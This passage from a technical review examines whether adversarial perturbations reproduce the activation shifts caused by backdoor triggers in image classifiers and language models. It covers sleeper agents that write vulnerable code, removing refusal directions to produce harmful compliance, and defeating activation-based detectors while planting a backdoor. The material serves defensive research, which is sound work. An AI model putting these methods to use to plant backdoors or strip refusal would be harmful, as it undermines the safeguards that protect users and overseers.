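which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores length. A perturbation one tenth as long as the trigger shift can have a cosine of 1 and still leave the model far from the trigger's state.

The share of the trigger shift that the perturbation explains does take length into account:

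$$1 - \frac{\|\Delta - \delta\|_2^2}{\|\Delta\|_2^2}$$

For the perturbation one tenth as long, this share is 19%. If one first rescales δ to the length that maximizes it, the share equals the square of the cosine, so a perturbation with a cosine of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the shift.

Correlation across neurons treats each neuron as a data point and tests whether the neurons that δ raises most are also the ones Δ raises most. It too ignores length, and it also ignores any change that all neurons share. The shifts (−1, 0, 1) and (4, 5, 6) have a correlation of 1 but a cosine of only 0.16. A cruder method is to list the neurons that change most under each shift and count how many appear on both lists.

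These measures weight all directions equally, but the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. An adversarial perturbation may therefore score low only because it lacks parts of the trigger shift that have no effect on the output, or score high despite lacking a small part that has a large effect.

One causal test is to remove the perturbation's direction from the activations of triggered inputs and see whether the trigger still works. Adding the perturbation to clean activations and seeing the planted behaviour is less informative, because the adversary searched for a perturbation that does this. But removing the direction may also destroy something else that the behaviour needs, such as the model's ability to recognise the target class.

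These similarity scores need a baseline. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With three neurons, the standard deviation is 0.58, so a cosine of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. With 768 neurons it is 0.036, so a cosine of 0.2 is more than five standard deviations from zero. However, real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so two unrelated changes to real inputs can be far more similar than two random vectors. A better baseline is an attack of the same kind and size that fails to produce the planted behaviour.

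### Adversarial images that resemble triggered ones

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with small pixel changes that make a classifier mislabel it. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) describes a way to detect such images. The defender plants a kind of backdoor, called a "trapdoor", in their own classifier. Attackers searching for an adversarial image tend to end up at the trapdoor because it is an easy way to lower their loss. The image they find then produces neuron activations that closely resemble the trapdoor's own, so the defender can detect the attack. But the defender designs the trapdoor to be easy to find, which someone planting a real backdoor has no reason to do.

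Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, reported a similar effect in ordinary backdoored classifiers. They ran untargeted attacks, which can succeed with any wrong label, on 10,000 images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. A clean classifier spread the attacked images about evenly over the wrong classes, but a backdoored one assigned more than 40% of them to the backdoor's target class.

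They also measured distances between activations after the last convolutional layer. For WaNet, a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image, adversarial images made against the backdoored model were 15.85 from the triggered images, while those made against a clean model were 48.13 away. The gap was smaller for an input-aware backdoor, which generates a different trigger for each image (28.66 against 40.42). *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of this work, found the same pattern on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes, where the adversarial images of backdoored models were closer to the triggered images than to the adversarial images of a clean model.

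Both papers suggest that adversarial attacks tend to activate the neurons that the trigger uses. Their measurements are weak evidence for this because they come from the end of the network, where activations that lead to the same output tend to be similar even if earlier layers processed the images differently. Niu and colleagues themselves attribute the similarity to the trigger and the attack both moving images towards the target class. Adversarial images made against a clean model mostly end up in other classes, so we would expect them to be further from triggered images even if the attack on the backdoored model had never activated the trigger's neurons.

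Mu and colleagues also proved a theorem for a linear classifier with a trigger that adds a fixed pattern *P* to the image. Suppose the attacker poisons ℓ training images, there are *K* classes, and the classifier separates the clean images with a margin of τ. Writing *A* for $\ell\|P\|^2$, the cosine between the adversarial perturbation and the trigger pattern is at least

$$\frac{(\sqrt{2}-1)\,A}{\sqrt{(\sqrt{2}-1)^2A^2 + \left(A + \frac{\sqrt{2}K}{e^{\tau}+K}\right)^2}}$$

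The formula is too weak to support their conclusion that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger. It gives a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the two, which grows with *A* but never exceeds 0.38, however many images the attacker poisons. A cosine of 0.38 corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees, at which the perturbation accounts for about 15% of the trigger pattern's squared norm. That is far above chance in an image with thousands of pixel values, and the true cosine may be higher than the bound, but the theorem does not rule out a perturbation that points mostly in other directions.

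### Reconstructing the trigger shift at the last hidden layer

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) aims to reconstruct the trigger-activated change, which is the average shift in activations that the trigger causes, without knowing the trigger. The method works at the last hidden layer, whose activations the final layer turns directly into class scores (logits). The defender has the model and 5% of its training data, all clean.

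Let $\hat{x}_i$ be the last hidden layer's activations for image *i*, and $w_j$ the weights that the final layer uses to score class *j*. For each class *k*, they look for the shortest vector $s_k$ that moves every clean image into that class:

$$\min_{s_k} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat{x}_i + s_k) \ge 0 \;\; \text{for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

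Each condition requires class *k* to score at least as high as class *j* on image *i*. The program leaves out the constants that the final layer adds to each class's score, but including them would not change the form of the solution. For each rival class, only the image that is hardest to move matters, since a shift that works for that image also works for the others. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, this reduces the number of conditions from 22,500 to nine.

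This is a universal perturbation with no size limit. The problem is a convex quadratic program, so a standard solver can find its one best solution. A mismatch with the trigger therefore cannot result from a poor search, as it can with gradient descent.

Iwahana and colleagues expect the shortest vector to resemble the trigger shift because attackers keep triggers faint to avoid notice, which should make the shift small, and because the shift is still enough to change the label. The first reason is doubtful, since a faint change to the pixels can have a large effect on the activations, and *MM-BD* found abnormally large activations in backdoored classifiers. A trigger may also move most images well past the boundary of the target class, whereas $s_k$ moves the hardest image only just far enough to reach it. The trigger shift and $s_k$ could therefore differ in length even if they point in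 the same direction.

The defender does not know the target class, so the method computes $s_k$ for every class and looks for one that is unusually short. Backdoor training pulls the boundary of the target class towards the clean images, which makes that class easier to reach. Each class is scored by how many standard deviations its vector's length is from the average over all classes. In tests of six kinds of backdoor on each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes), the target class had the shortest vector in all 18 models. On CIFAR-10 it scored between −2.35 and −2.92, close to the lowest possible score for ten classes, which is −3. No other class in those models scored below −0.55, and the lowest score in a clean model was −1.48. These results are good evidence that the target class is easy to reach, but they do not show that its shortest vector matches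 the shift the trigger causes.

For backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the researchers plotted the target class's vector against the activation change caused by the true trigger, neuron by neuron. They describe the two as strongly similar and correlated but give no correlation coefficient. They also compared lists of the most affected neurons. Their vector was better than earlier methods at identifying the neurons the trigger changes most, and it did so more consistently across the three datasets.

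### What removing the backdoor says about the match

To remove the backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues retrained the model to label clean images correctly both with and without the target class's vector added to their activations. This is close to LAT with a fixed universal perturbation at the last hidden layer. As a check, they repeated the training with a vector for a randomly chosen class at each step. The table gives averages over the six kinds of backdoor.

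| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate before training | 99.71% | 98.95% | 99.82% |
| After training with the target class's vector | 2.43% | 2.39% | 0.41% |
| After training with random classes' vectors | 4.73% | 4.24% | 3.94% |
| Clean accuracy before training | 93.73% | 94.23% | 62.16% |
| Clean accuracy after training with the target class's vector | 92.24% | 93.94% | 58.88% |

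The method works well as a defence, but the third row makes it hard to attribute that success to the match with the trigger shift. On TinyImageNet, random choice picks the target class's vector only about once in 200 steps, yet the training removed most of the backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that these occasional steps are enough. But the model may only need training to resist large shifts in its last hidden layer, whichever class they lead to. An earlier method that trains on adversarial images, without trying to reconstruct the trigger shift, reduced attack success rates even further, to 1.14% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on GTSRB.

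The researchers do not report how well the vector matched each trigger separately, but how much of each backdoor survived is an indirect sign. On CIFAR-10, the weakest result was for BadNets, whose trigger is a small visible patch and still worked 10.88% of the time. On GTSRB, the weakest results were for Blend, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image (7.06%), and BadNets (6.78%). These two responded only when the perturbed images were weighted more heavily. The researchers could see this because they had the triggers, but a defender would have to choose the weight without them.

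Pruning the neurons that the vector marked as most important, instead of retraining, gives a different ranking. Lira, which uses a learned, nearly invisible trigger, was the CIFAR-10 backdoor that best survived pruning. It still worked 87.60% of the time, whereas retraining had reduced its success rate to 0.11%. Pruning alone reduced the input-aware backdoor's success rate to 0.32%. Pruning can fail even if the vector matches the trigger shift perfectly, since the shift may be spread over more neurons than were deleted. So neither ranking reliably shows which trigger the vector matched worst.

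### The part of the shift that the final layer cannot see

The solution of the quadratic program has a simple form:

$$s_k = \sum_{j \ne k} \lambda_j \,(w_k - w_j), \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is zero unless class *k*'s score only just matches class *j*'s. The vector is therefore a combination of the differences between class *k*'s weights and those of each other class. CIFAR-10 gives only nine such differences, while the last hidden layer of the ResNet-18 used has 512 neurons. The method cannot recover any part of the trigger shift that lies outside the nine dimensions these differences span.

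Suppose there are two classes and three neurons. The final layer scores the ordinary class by the first neuron, so $w_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, and the target class by the second, so $w_2 = (0, 1, 0)$. A clean image produces activations (3, 1, 2), so the ordinary class scores 3 and the target class scores 1. The same image with the trigger produces (1, 3, 8), which reverses the scores. The trigger shift is (−2, 2, 6).

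The only available difference between class weight vectors is $w_2 - w_1 = (-1, 1, 0)$. This is also the shortest vector that brings the target class level with the other class, and adding it moves the activation to (2, 2, 2). Its cosine with the trigger shift is 0.43, so even at the best length it accounts for only 18% of the shift's squared length. Because its third component is zero, it reproduces none of the trigger's increase of 6 in the third neuron.

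That increase doesn't affect the output, because neither class's score depends on the third neuron. In general, a change at right angles to every $w_k - w_j$ shifts all the scores by the same amount, so the model's probabilities stay the same. The missing part therefore makes no difference at the final layer, and a vector with a low cosine can still have the same effect on the probabilities as the trigger. But the retraining also changes the class weights, so the scores may then depend on the third neuron.

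If the correlation in the plots is as strong as the researchers say, the method must have been able to reproduce most of the trigger shift. That would not be surprising, because training encourages activations to vary in the directions that the final layer uses. Any image classified as the target class is therefore likely to have activations shifted in those directions, with or without a trigger. A useful control would compare the vector with the average difference in activations between genuine images of the target class and images of other classes. If that difference matched the vector as well as the trigger shift does, the vector would represent the class rather than the trigger.

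### Trigger directions in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, written [CLS], collects information from the patches, and its final state determines the label. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied publicly available backdoored vision transformers, each with 12 layers. With full knowledge of the triggers, they averaged the trigger shift over pairs of clean and triggered images at every layer and called the result the backdoor direction.

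The first experiment tested whether this direction controls the backdoor. The results below are averages over the 33 models whose triggers originally worked at least 90% of the time.

| Intervention at one layer | On [CLS] only | On all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to clean images: share that go to the target class | 67.6% | 93.7% |
| Subtract it from triggered images: share that return to their correct class | 21.3% | 53.8% |

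Next they edited the weights so that no layer could write anything along the direction, a technique called orthogonalisation. If $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, each weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$$

This reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one clear failure was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset, where it still worked 53.9% of the time in the model trained with 5% poisoned data.

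Some detailed results show how this kind of test can mislead. In the CIFAR-100 model with 5% poisoned data and a TrojanNN trigger (a fixed visible patch), the edit reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0. But the share of genuine target-class images that the model labelled correctly also fell, from 90% to 0. The edit had removed the model's ability to recognise the target class along with the backdoor. Overall accuracy dropped by only 1.5 percentage points because the class makes up 1% of the test images. In the WaNet model, the share of target-class images labelled correctly fell from 75% to 14%. So even the true average trigger shift can represent the target class as well as the presence of the trigger, and a perturbation may match it for either reason.

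Signals from faint triggers spread over the whole image reach [CLS] at an earlier layer than signals from fixed, visible triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that each patch contains enough of a faint trigger for the model to detect it there, whereas a fixed pattern looks different in different patches.

### Adversarial images compared with the trigger, layer by layer

Karayalçin and colleagues then attacked the images with projected gradient descent, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the [CLS] activations and the backdoor direction. Because the attack changes pixels, it produces only states that an input can reach, but it is also only indirect evidence about adversaries that perturb activations.

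The table shows average cosines for CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoned training data, starting from 3,200 clean images. The numbers in brackets are a control, for attacked images that were not classified as the target class. BPP is a faint trigger that reduces the number of colour levels in the image.

| Trigger | Images that went to the target class | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
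| BPP | 1,327 | −0.41 (−0.32) | 0.80 (0.23) | 0.87 (0.12) |
| WaNet | 128 | 0.11 (0.25) | 0.68 (−0.13) | 0.73 (−0.06) |
| BadNets | 243 | 0.08 (0.06) | 0.05 (0.06) | 0.29 (−0.02) |
| TrojanNN | 22 | −0.29 (−0.34) | 0.10 (0.12) | 0.38 (0.00) |
| Blended | 7 | 0.35 (0.51) | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.23 (0.00) |

For BPP and WaNet, the match is strong from the middle of the network onwards, and the control images don't show it. This is the best evidence here that an attack can find a backdoor's mechanism without knowing the trigger. For the other three triggers, the match at layer 6 is at most slightly better than the control's. It rises only near the output, where any image classified as the target class would probably show some similarity.

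The limit on pixel changes probably explains much of this. Under it, the attack can change many pixels slightly, as faint triggers do, but can't change a few pixels a great deal, as BadNets and TrojanNN do. The attack could still cause similar activations through other pixel changes.

Results at layer 1 show why random vectors are not a sufficient baseline. With SSBA, a faint trigger that differs from image to image, the CIFAR-100 images that missed the target class had an average cosine of −0.59 with the backdoor direction. That is about 16 standard deviations from zero for random directions in a model with width 768. Since the attack failed on these images, its success cannot explain the similarity.

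The match can also vary between models with the same trigger. On TinyImageNet with SSBA and 10% poisoned data, 2,224 of the 3,200 attacked images were classified as the target class, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 at layer 6. With 5% poisoned data, only 123 were, and their average cosine similarity was 0.30, although the trigger itself worked almost equally well in the two models.

These results qualify the earlier finding of Mu and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, many attacked images were again classified as the target class, but on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet the target class was often not the most common prediction. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the earlier pattern occurs mainly on datasets with few classes. The number of classes may not be the full explanation, since Mu and colleagues also saw the pattern on GTSRB, which has 43 classes, but they used convolutional networks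 and adjusted the attack's settings for each backdoor.

Even on CIFAR-10, some attacks reached the target class without following the trigger's direction. In the WaNet model with 10% poisoned data, 1,203 of the 3,200 attacked images went to the target class, but their average cosine with the backdoor direction was only 0.23 at layers 8 and 11. At layer 8 the standard deviation was 0.51, so some images matched the direction closely while others moved away from it. The number of attacks that reach the target class is therefore a poor measure of whether they reproduce the trigger's state.

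Results differed when the attack started from triggered images and aimed to change the model's prediction from the target class to another. Depending on the backdoor, roughly 20% to 50% of the CIFAR-100 images returned to their original class. In the models with 10% poisoned data, these images had average cosines between −0.82 and −0.93 at layer 11 for six of the seven triggers, so the attack nearly reversed the trigger's average effect there. The average for the seventh, TrojanNN, was −0.66. Earlier work had found that attacks need more steps to change the label of a triggered image than that of a clean one, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute to this reversal.

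The control images weaken that interpretation. For the same six triggers, images that ended up in another wrong class had cosines nearly as strong, between −0.70 and −0.92, so much of the cosine at this depth may reflect only that the images left the target class. For example, with the input-aware trigger and 5% poisoned data, the cosine for images that returned to their original class was close to zero at layers 9 and 10, then fell to −0.78 at layer 11.

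There is still reason to expect a closer match when the attack starts from a triggered image, because it has to overcome the signal that is holding the image in the target class. An attack on a clean image can use any route into that class. However, defenders can only attack clean images, and the match for those attacks was strong for some faint triggers and weak for visible patches.

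## What triggers do to activations in language models

In image classifiers, adversarial attacks closely matched the activation changes caused by some triggers but hardly matched those caused by others. There is less evidence for language models, and much of the argument draws on the observation behind Zeng and colleagues' shared perturbation, that a trigger seems to shift the activations of different prompts in much the same direction.

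### The drift at layer 9

Zeng and colleagues examined six backdoored models of about 7 billion parameters. Four were versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat that answered harmful requests when a trigger of 12 or 2 tokens appeared at the start or end of the prompt. The fifth was a version of Llama-2-7b in which an 8-token trigger had the same effect because an attacker had tampered with the human feedback used in training. The sixth was their copy of the code-writing sleeper agent. For each model, they plotted the activations at layer 9 of 32, for prompts with and without the trigger, along the first two principal components, the two directions in which the activations vary most.

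In every model, the trigger shifted the prompts' activations in a consistent direction. Zeng and colleagues call this a "relatively uniform drift", though they omit "relatively" in the conference version's abstract, and conclude that a single perturbation can approximate a backdoor. They say in both versions that the drift occurs whatever the trigger makes the model do, but five of the six models had the same planted behaviour, answering harmful requests. Each model also has its own plot, so the plots show only that prompts given to the same model move alike, not that different triggers cause the same shift.

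Even within one model, a two-dimensional plot can make the drift look more uniform than it is. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and the trigger moves every prompt by 10 along one of them. It also moves every prompt by 0.5 along each of the other 4,095, with a pattern of signs that differs from prompt to prompt. If the prompts are otherwise similar, the first principal component follows the shared direction, and the plot shows every prompt moving the same way by the same distance. But the part that varies between prompts has a length of 32, so the shared part accounts for only 9% of the shift's squared length. The shifts of two different prompts have an average cosine of about 0.09.

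Adding the shared vector to a plain prompt would then leave the model 32 units from the state the trigger causes. This might not matter, since the later layers may respond only to the shared part. One could test this by adding the average drift to plain prompts and checking whether the planted behaviour appears. Zeng and colleagues do not report such a test, or any figure for how uniform the drift is.

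They also never compare the perturbation their adversary finds with the drift they measured, although they had both. No follow-up seems to make this comparison either. No direct measurement therefore supports the claim that an optimised perturbation stands in for a trigger in a language model.

### Trigger or behaviour

These models refuse a plain harmful request but comply with the same request when it includes the trigger. The activation drift between the two cases must therefore include whatever distinguishes a model about to refuse from one about to comply. Zeng and colleagues note the resemblance to earlier findings that a consistent direction in the activations controls refusal.

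Other work on backdoors supports this reading. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* compared harmful requests with and without a trigger in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both kinds of request produced similar activations in the first layer, but in deeper layers the activations for triggered requests came to resemble those for harmless ones. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) found that a trigger in an earlier turn of a conversation weakens the model's internal signal for refusal.

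As with the target class in image classifiers, a perturbation may match the trigger shift only because both lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the trigger shift has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction from refusal to compliance, and the adversary's perturbation lies exactly along that direction. The perturbation then also has a cosine of 0.6 with the trigger shift, far above chance, even though the adversary has found nothing specific to the backdoor. The same attack on a clean model would probably find nearly the same vector. A fair baseline would therefore be the shift caused by an unrelated jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a harmful request without the trigger.

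Another control is to add the trigger to prompts where it doesn't change the answer. Any remaining drift must come from the trigger itself. Anthropic ran a similar comparison in 2024 with its original sleeper agents.

### Linear probes on sleeper agents

The code-writing sleeper agent misbehaves only on coding questions and answers other questions normally in either year. Anthropic's researchers tried to predict from the activations whether the model was about to misbehave, using a linear probe, which projects an activation onto a fixed direction to get a single number.

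The researchers got the direction from two short texts. In both, someone asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. They subtracted the last-token activations of the "yes" text from those of the "no" text, then projected the last-token activations of each test prompt onto the difference. Neither text contains the trigger or any code, and they applied this probe to the prompt before the model had written anything.

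The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to misbehaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 50%. Probes based on similar questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with different base models, triggers and planted behaviours. As one would hope, the method did not work on Claude 2 without sleeper agent training.

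These figures are strong evidence that triggered states are linearly separable from plain ones, but much weaker evidence about whether the probe's direction matches the trigger shift. If both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 99.3% means their averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. A trigger shift 35 standard deviations long would produce this gap even if its cosine with the probe's direction were only 0.1.

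As a control, Anthropic tested random directions as detectors. Most performed poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%. In a layer of width 4,096, the closest of 1,000 random directions to the trigger shift would typically have a cosine of only about 0.05 with it. That such a weakly aligned direction could work so well suggests that the shift is large compared with the ordinary variation between prompts, which would make it harder for an adversary limited to small perturbations to reproduce.

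To see why detection was so easy, the researchers computed the principal components of the activations for coding questions. About 45% of the way through the network, the first component separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts. The same component barely separated the two years for questions unrelated to code, even though the dates differed in the same way. The component therefore mostly reflects the coming misbehaviour rather than the date.

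The shift depends heavily on what the prompt asks for, so "uniform drift" is a misleading description of this backdoor. This dependence partly favours LAT, because an adversary optimised to produce vulnerable code should push the model into a state in which it is about to write such code. But that state may differ from the one the trigger causes, and training against it may not affect how the model recognises the date.

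Planted backdoors may also be unusually easy to detect from activations. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the clear separation comes partly from how they inserted the backdoor, and they don't know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.94 for activation-based detectors on a model with a simple, well-learned trigger, but it also cites a demonstration that an attacker can defeat such detectors by penalising any separation between clean and triggered activations while planting the backdoor.

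### One direction, a few heads or many

A shared perturbation is most plausible if a trigger acts through a simple mechanism. Researchers have reported both simple and complicated mechanisms, partly because they looked at different parts of the model.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that a single direction per layer captures most of a backdoor's behaviour. Their method requires the trigger. They average the activations of triggered and ordinary responses separately, subtract one average from the other, and remove the part of the difference that lies along the ordinary average. They then edit the weights so that layers 12 to 34 can no longer write along the resulting direction.

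However, they average over the tokens of the model's *response*. If the trigger makes the model write hostile text, the average includes activations from processing hostile text, regardless of why the model wrote it. The direction may therefore represent the planted behaviour at least as much as the trigger. In Qwen3-4B with a backdoor that changes the sentiment of answers, removing the direction also made the model more willing to produce harmful content. Kim and colleagues trace this to an overlap between the backdoor's direction and several directions involved in refusal, even though the backdoor was not designed to unlock harmful answers.

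Other studies look at attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in the layers that mattered most to a backdoor reduced attack success rates by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. When the researchers planted further backdoors in a model that already had one, the critical layer moved from layer 18 to layer 4. A defender who always attacks the same layer could therefore target the right layer for one backdoor and the wrong layer for another. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes an earlier framework, Backdoor Attribution, which scores each head by the effect of disabling it, then combines the most important heads into a vector that strengthens the backdoor when added and weakens it when subtracted.

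The backdoor in Gaperon-8B, whose Latin trigger switches the output to French, is more spread out. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* copied the output of one head at a time from a run with the trigger into a run with a corrupted trigger. No head in layers 3 to 6 restored more than about 3% of the preference for French, and the top ten together restored 20% to 25%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those in *Backdoor Collapse*, because disabling a head tests whether the backdoor needs it, while copying its output tests how much the head can restore by itself. Gaperon's developers also planted the trigger during pretraining, which may produce a different mechanism from fine-tuning.

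Many heads can still produce a simple result in the residual stream, since each adds its output to the same vector. In Gaperon-8B, the signal ends up at the last token of the trigger. Replacing the state there, at any layer, with one from a corrupted run almost completely removed the preference for French. This is encouraging for attacks on the last few token positions, at least when the trigger is at the end of the prompt, as it was in these experiments. The study measured only the first token of the continuation, so it doesn't show what later answer tokens attend to.

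The trigger doesn't have to be exact, either. Its three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six orders, and about 70% of the time in reverse order. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that variants of a trigger could set off the backdoors it studied. So a range of states produces the planted behaviour, and an adversary can aim for any of them rather than only the state caused by one exact phrase.

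### The ordinary route to the same output

An adversary that aims at French output might use the model's ordinary mechanism for producing French. Whether that would help reproduce the trigger's internal state depends on how much of this mechanism the trigger also uses. Lasnier and colleagues ranked attention heads by their effect on the output language, once for the triggers and once for ordinary French or German text. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, compared with almost none expected by chance. The three most prominent shared heads for French in Gaperon-8B are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, so much of the sharing happens close to the output.

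In the middle layers, the trigger and ordinary French text appear to produce different states. Probes trained to distinguish French from English text classified triggered prompts as English from layer 17 through layer 26, although the trigger's signal was present throughout. This is better evidence of a difference than the claim in *Latent Detour* that the signal is orthogonal to the model's direction for French. The paper's own measurements support that claim only weakly, because at layers 16 to 29 the French direction varied too much between sentence pairs to give a stable axis for comparison.

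Antoun and colleagues came closest to testing whether a fixed vector can replace a trigger. They used sparse autoencoders to find directions that respond to Gaperon-8B's German trigger. Removing the directions they found at layer 15 reduced the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in German from 92% to zero. But adding any one of them to an English prompt without the trigger produced German at most 7% of the time.

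They then trained autoencoders on text that contained no triggers. One direction from these autoencoders made the model switch to German on 93% of plain prompts. So a single vector derived from trigger-free text can reliably produce the planted behaviour, while directions taken from the trigger's own activations can fail to produce it. An adversary searching for German output would probably find a vector of the first kind.

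A defender would most like to know whether blocking that direction also stops the trigger. Antoun and colleagues could not test this, because passing the activations through the autoencoder already stopped the German trigger from working. Their failure to induce German does not rule out a fixed vector that reproduces the trigger, because they added one direction at a time and the trigger may need several. German also made up less than 1% of the model's training text, so this trigger may be harder to imitate than one for a behaviour that was common in that text.

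Adding the same vector to different prompts can also have different effects on a model's computation. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained a vector, always added at the last token, to make a model choose risky options only when a particular cue was present. The vector produced this conditional behaviour on prompts like those in training but did poorly on held-out tests. The paper tentatively suggests that the vector changes what attention responds to, so it has an effect only when the cue is present.

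### Jailbreaks and the refusal direction

Researchers have compared internal directions with the effects of real inputs more directly for jailbreaks. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, started from earlier work on a "refusal direction". One computes it by averaging the last-token activations for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Removing it means replacing a state *h* with

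$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h + \bar{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\bar{r}$ is the average component along it for harmless requests. The model then often answers harmful requests.

Researchers ran four kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B and averaged the activation shift that each caused on the prompts that succeeded. At most layers, the shifts pointed away from refusal much more than expected by chance. As a baseline, they used the difference between the average activations of two random groups of the same requests, which is a fairer comparison than random vectors.

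They also ran a causal test. While the model processed a successful jailbreak, they reset the activation's component along the refusal direction to its average value for the original harmful requests and left the rest unchanged. This disabled all four kinds of attack, so the jailbreaks depended on changing this component, even if they also changed much else.

Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation an adversary could add, but their evidence is weak. They compared the direction with 99 random vectors of the same length, and it ranked near the top only when they took it from the last few layers. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions is a very poor attack. A proper test would compare the direction with a vector found by gradient descent, which would also have shown how closely an optimised perturbation resembles the effect of a jailbreak.

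Their training results are more informative. Their method, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is missing from its activations. They compared ReFAT with a LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered under three attacks.

| Attack | No further training | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
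| Searching for a suffix (GCG) | 27.1% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 29.9% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 53.3% | 45.0% | 10.4% |

LAT protected better than ReFAT against searched suffixes, but removing the refusal direction still worked almost as well as an attack as it had before. If the LAT adversary had often found perturbations with the same effect as removing that direction, training should have made the model much more resistant to its removal, as ReFAT did. The adversary therefore probably relied on other changes, or its size limit kept it from removing the direction completely. LAT improved resistance to text attacks without fixing the weakness those attacks seem to use. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the LAT model had different training data.

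### The refusal direction after LAT

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how LAT changes this direction. They used Casper and colleagues' code to train Llama-2-7b-chat with perturbations to the residual stream at layer 4, and trained another copy with perturbations to the token embeddings. They then computed the difference in activations for each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions.

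| Model | First direction | Second direction | Refusals left after removing the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| Embedding attacks | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, but refusal became more concentrated. They call the LAT model notably more vulnerable than the original to the removal of its own refusal direction, but this overstates the result, because the confidence intervals for 20.4% and 16.9% overlap. More notably, LAT brought no improvement, while attacks on embeddings did. The LAT model's refusal direction was also the most effective one to remove from all three models.

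The analysis covers the trained model, not the perturbations used to train it, so it is indirect evidence about what the adversary did. But it agrees with Yu and colleagues' results for a different model and a different version of LAT. Training against optimised perturbations did not make either model robust to the removal of its refusal direction. One reason may be that removal acts on every layer, whereas Abbas and colleagues' adversary acted only on layer 4 and within a size limit.

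### From jailbreaks to triggers

The jailbreak results probably apply in part to triggers that make a model give harmful answers. Such a trigger has to overcome refusal, so part of the activation shift it causes is likely to run against the refusal direction. An adversary optimized to make the answer begin with "Sure" may push activations the same way. A researcher who knows the trigger can also run the same causal test on the direction the adversary finds.

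A jailbreak works on a model that wasn't trained to respond to it, whereas poisoned training can create a new mechanism for producing the harmful answer, and that mechanism need not involve refusal. Even without such training, some jailbreaks seem to bypass the refusal direction. The suffixes that still worked against ReFAT often made the model answer in Italian or in slang, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the direction, computed from ordinary English requests, did not capture harmful requests in such settings.

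Other planted behaviours may not involve refusal. A sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code is answering a harmless request both with and without the trigger. A defender could compute a direction from examples of safe and vulnerable code, but the German trigger in Gaperon shows that the vector that best produces a behaviour on plain prompts may not be the one the trigger uses.

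## What successful and failed removals say about the match

Without a direct comparison between optimised perturbations and trigger shifts in language models, the best evidence is indirect. Researchers plant a backdoor, train the model against activation attacks without showing it the trigger, then test whether the trigger still works.

### Why a removal might succeed

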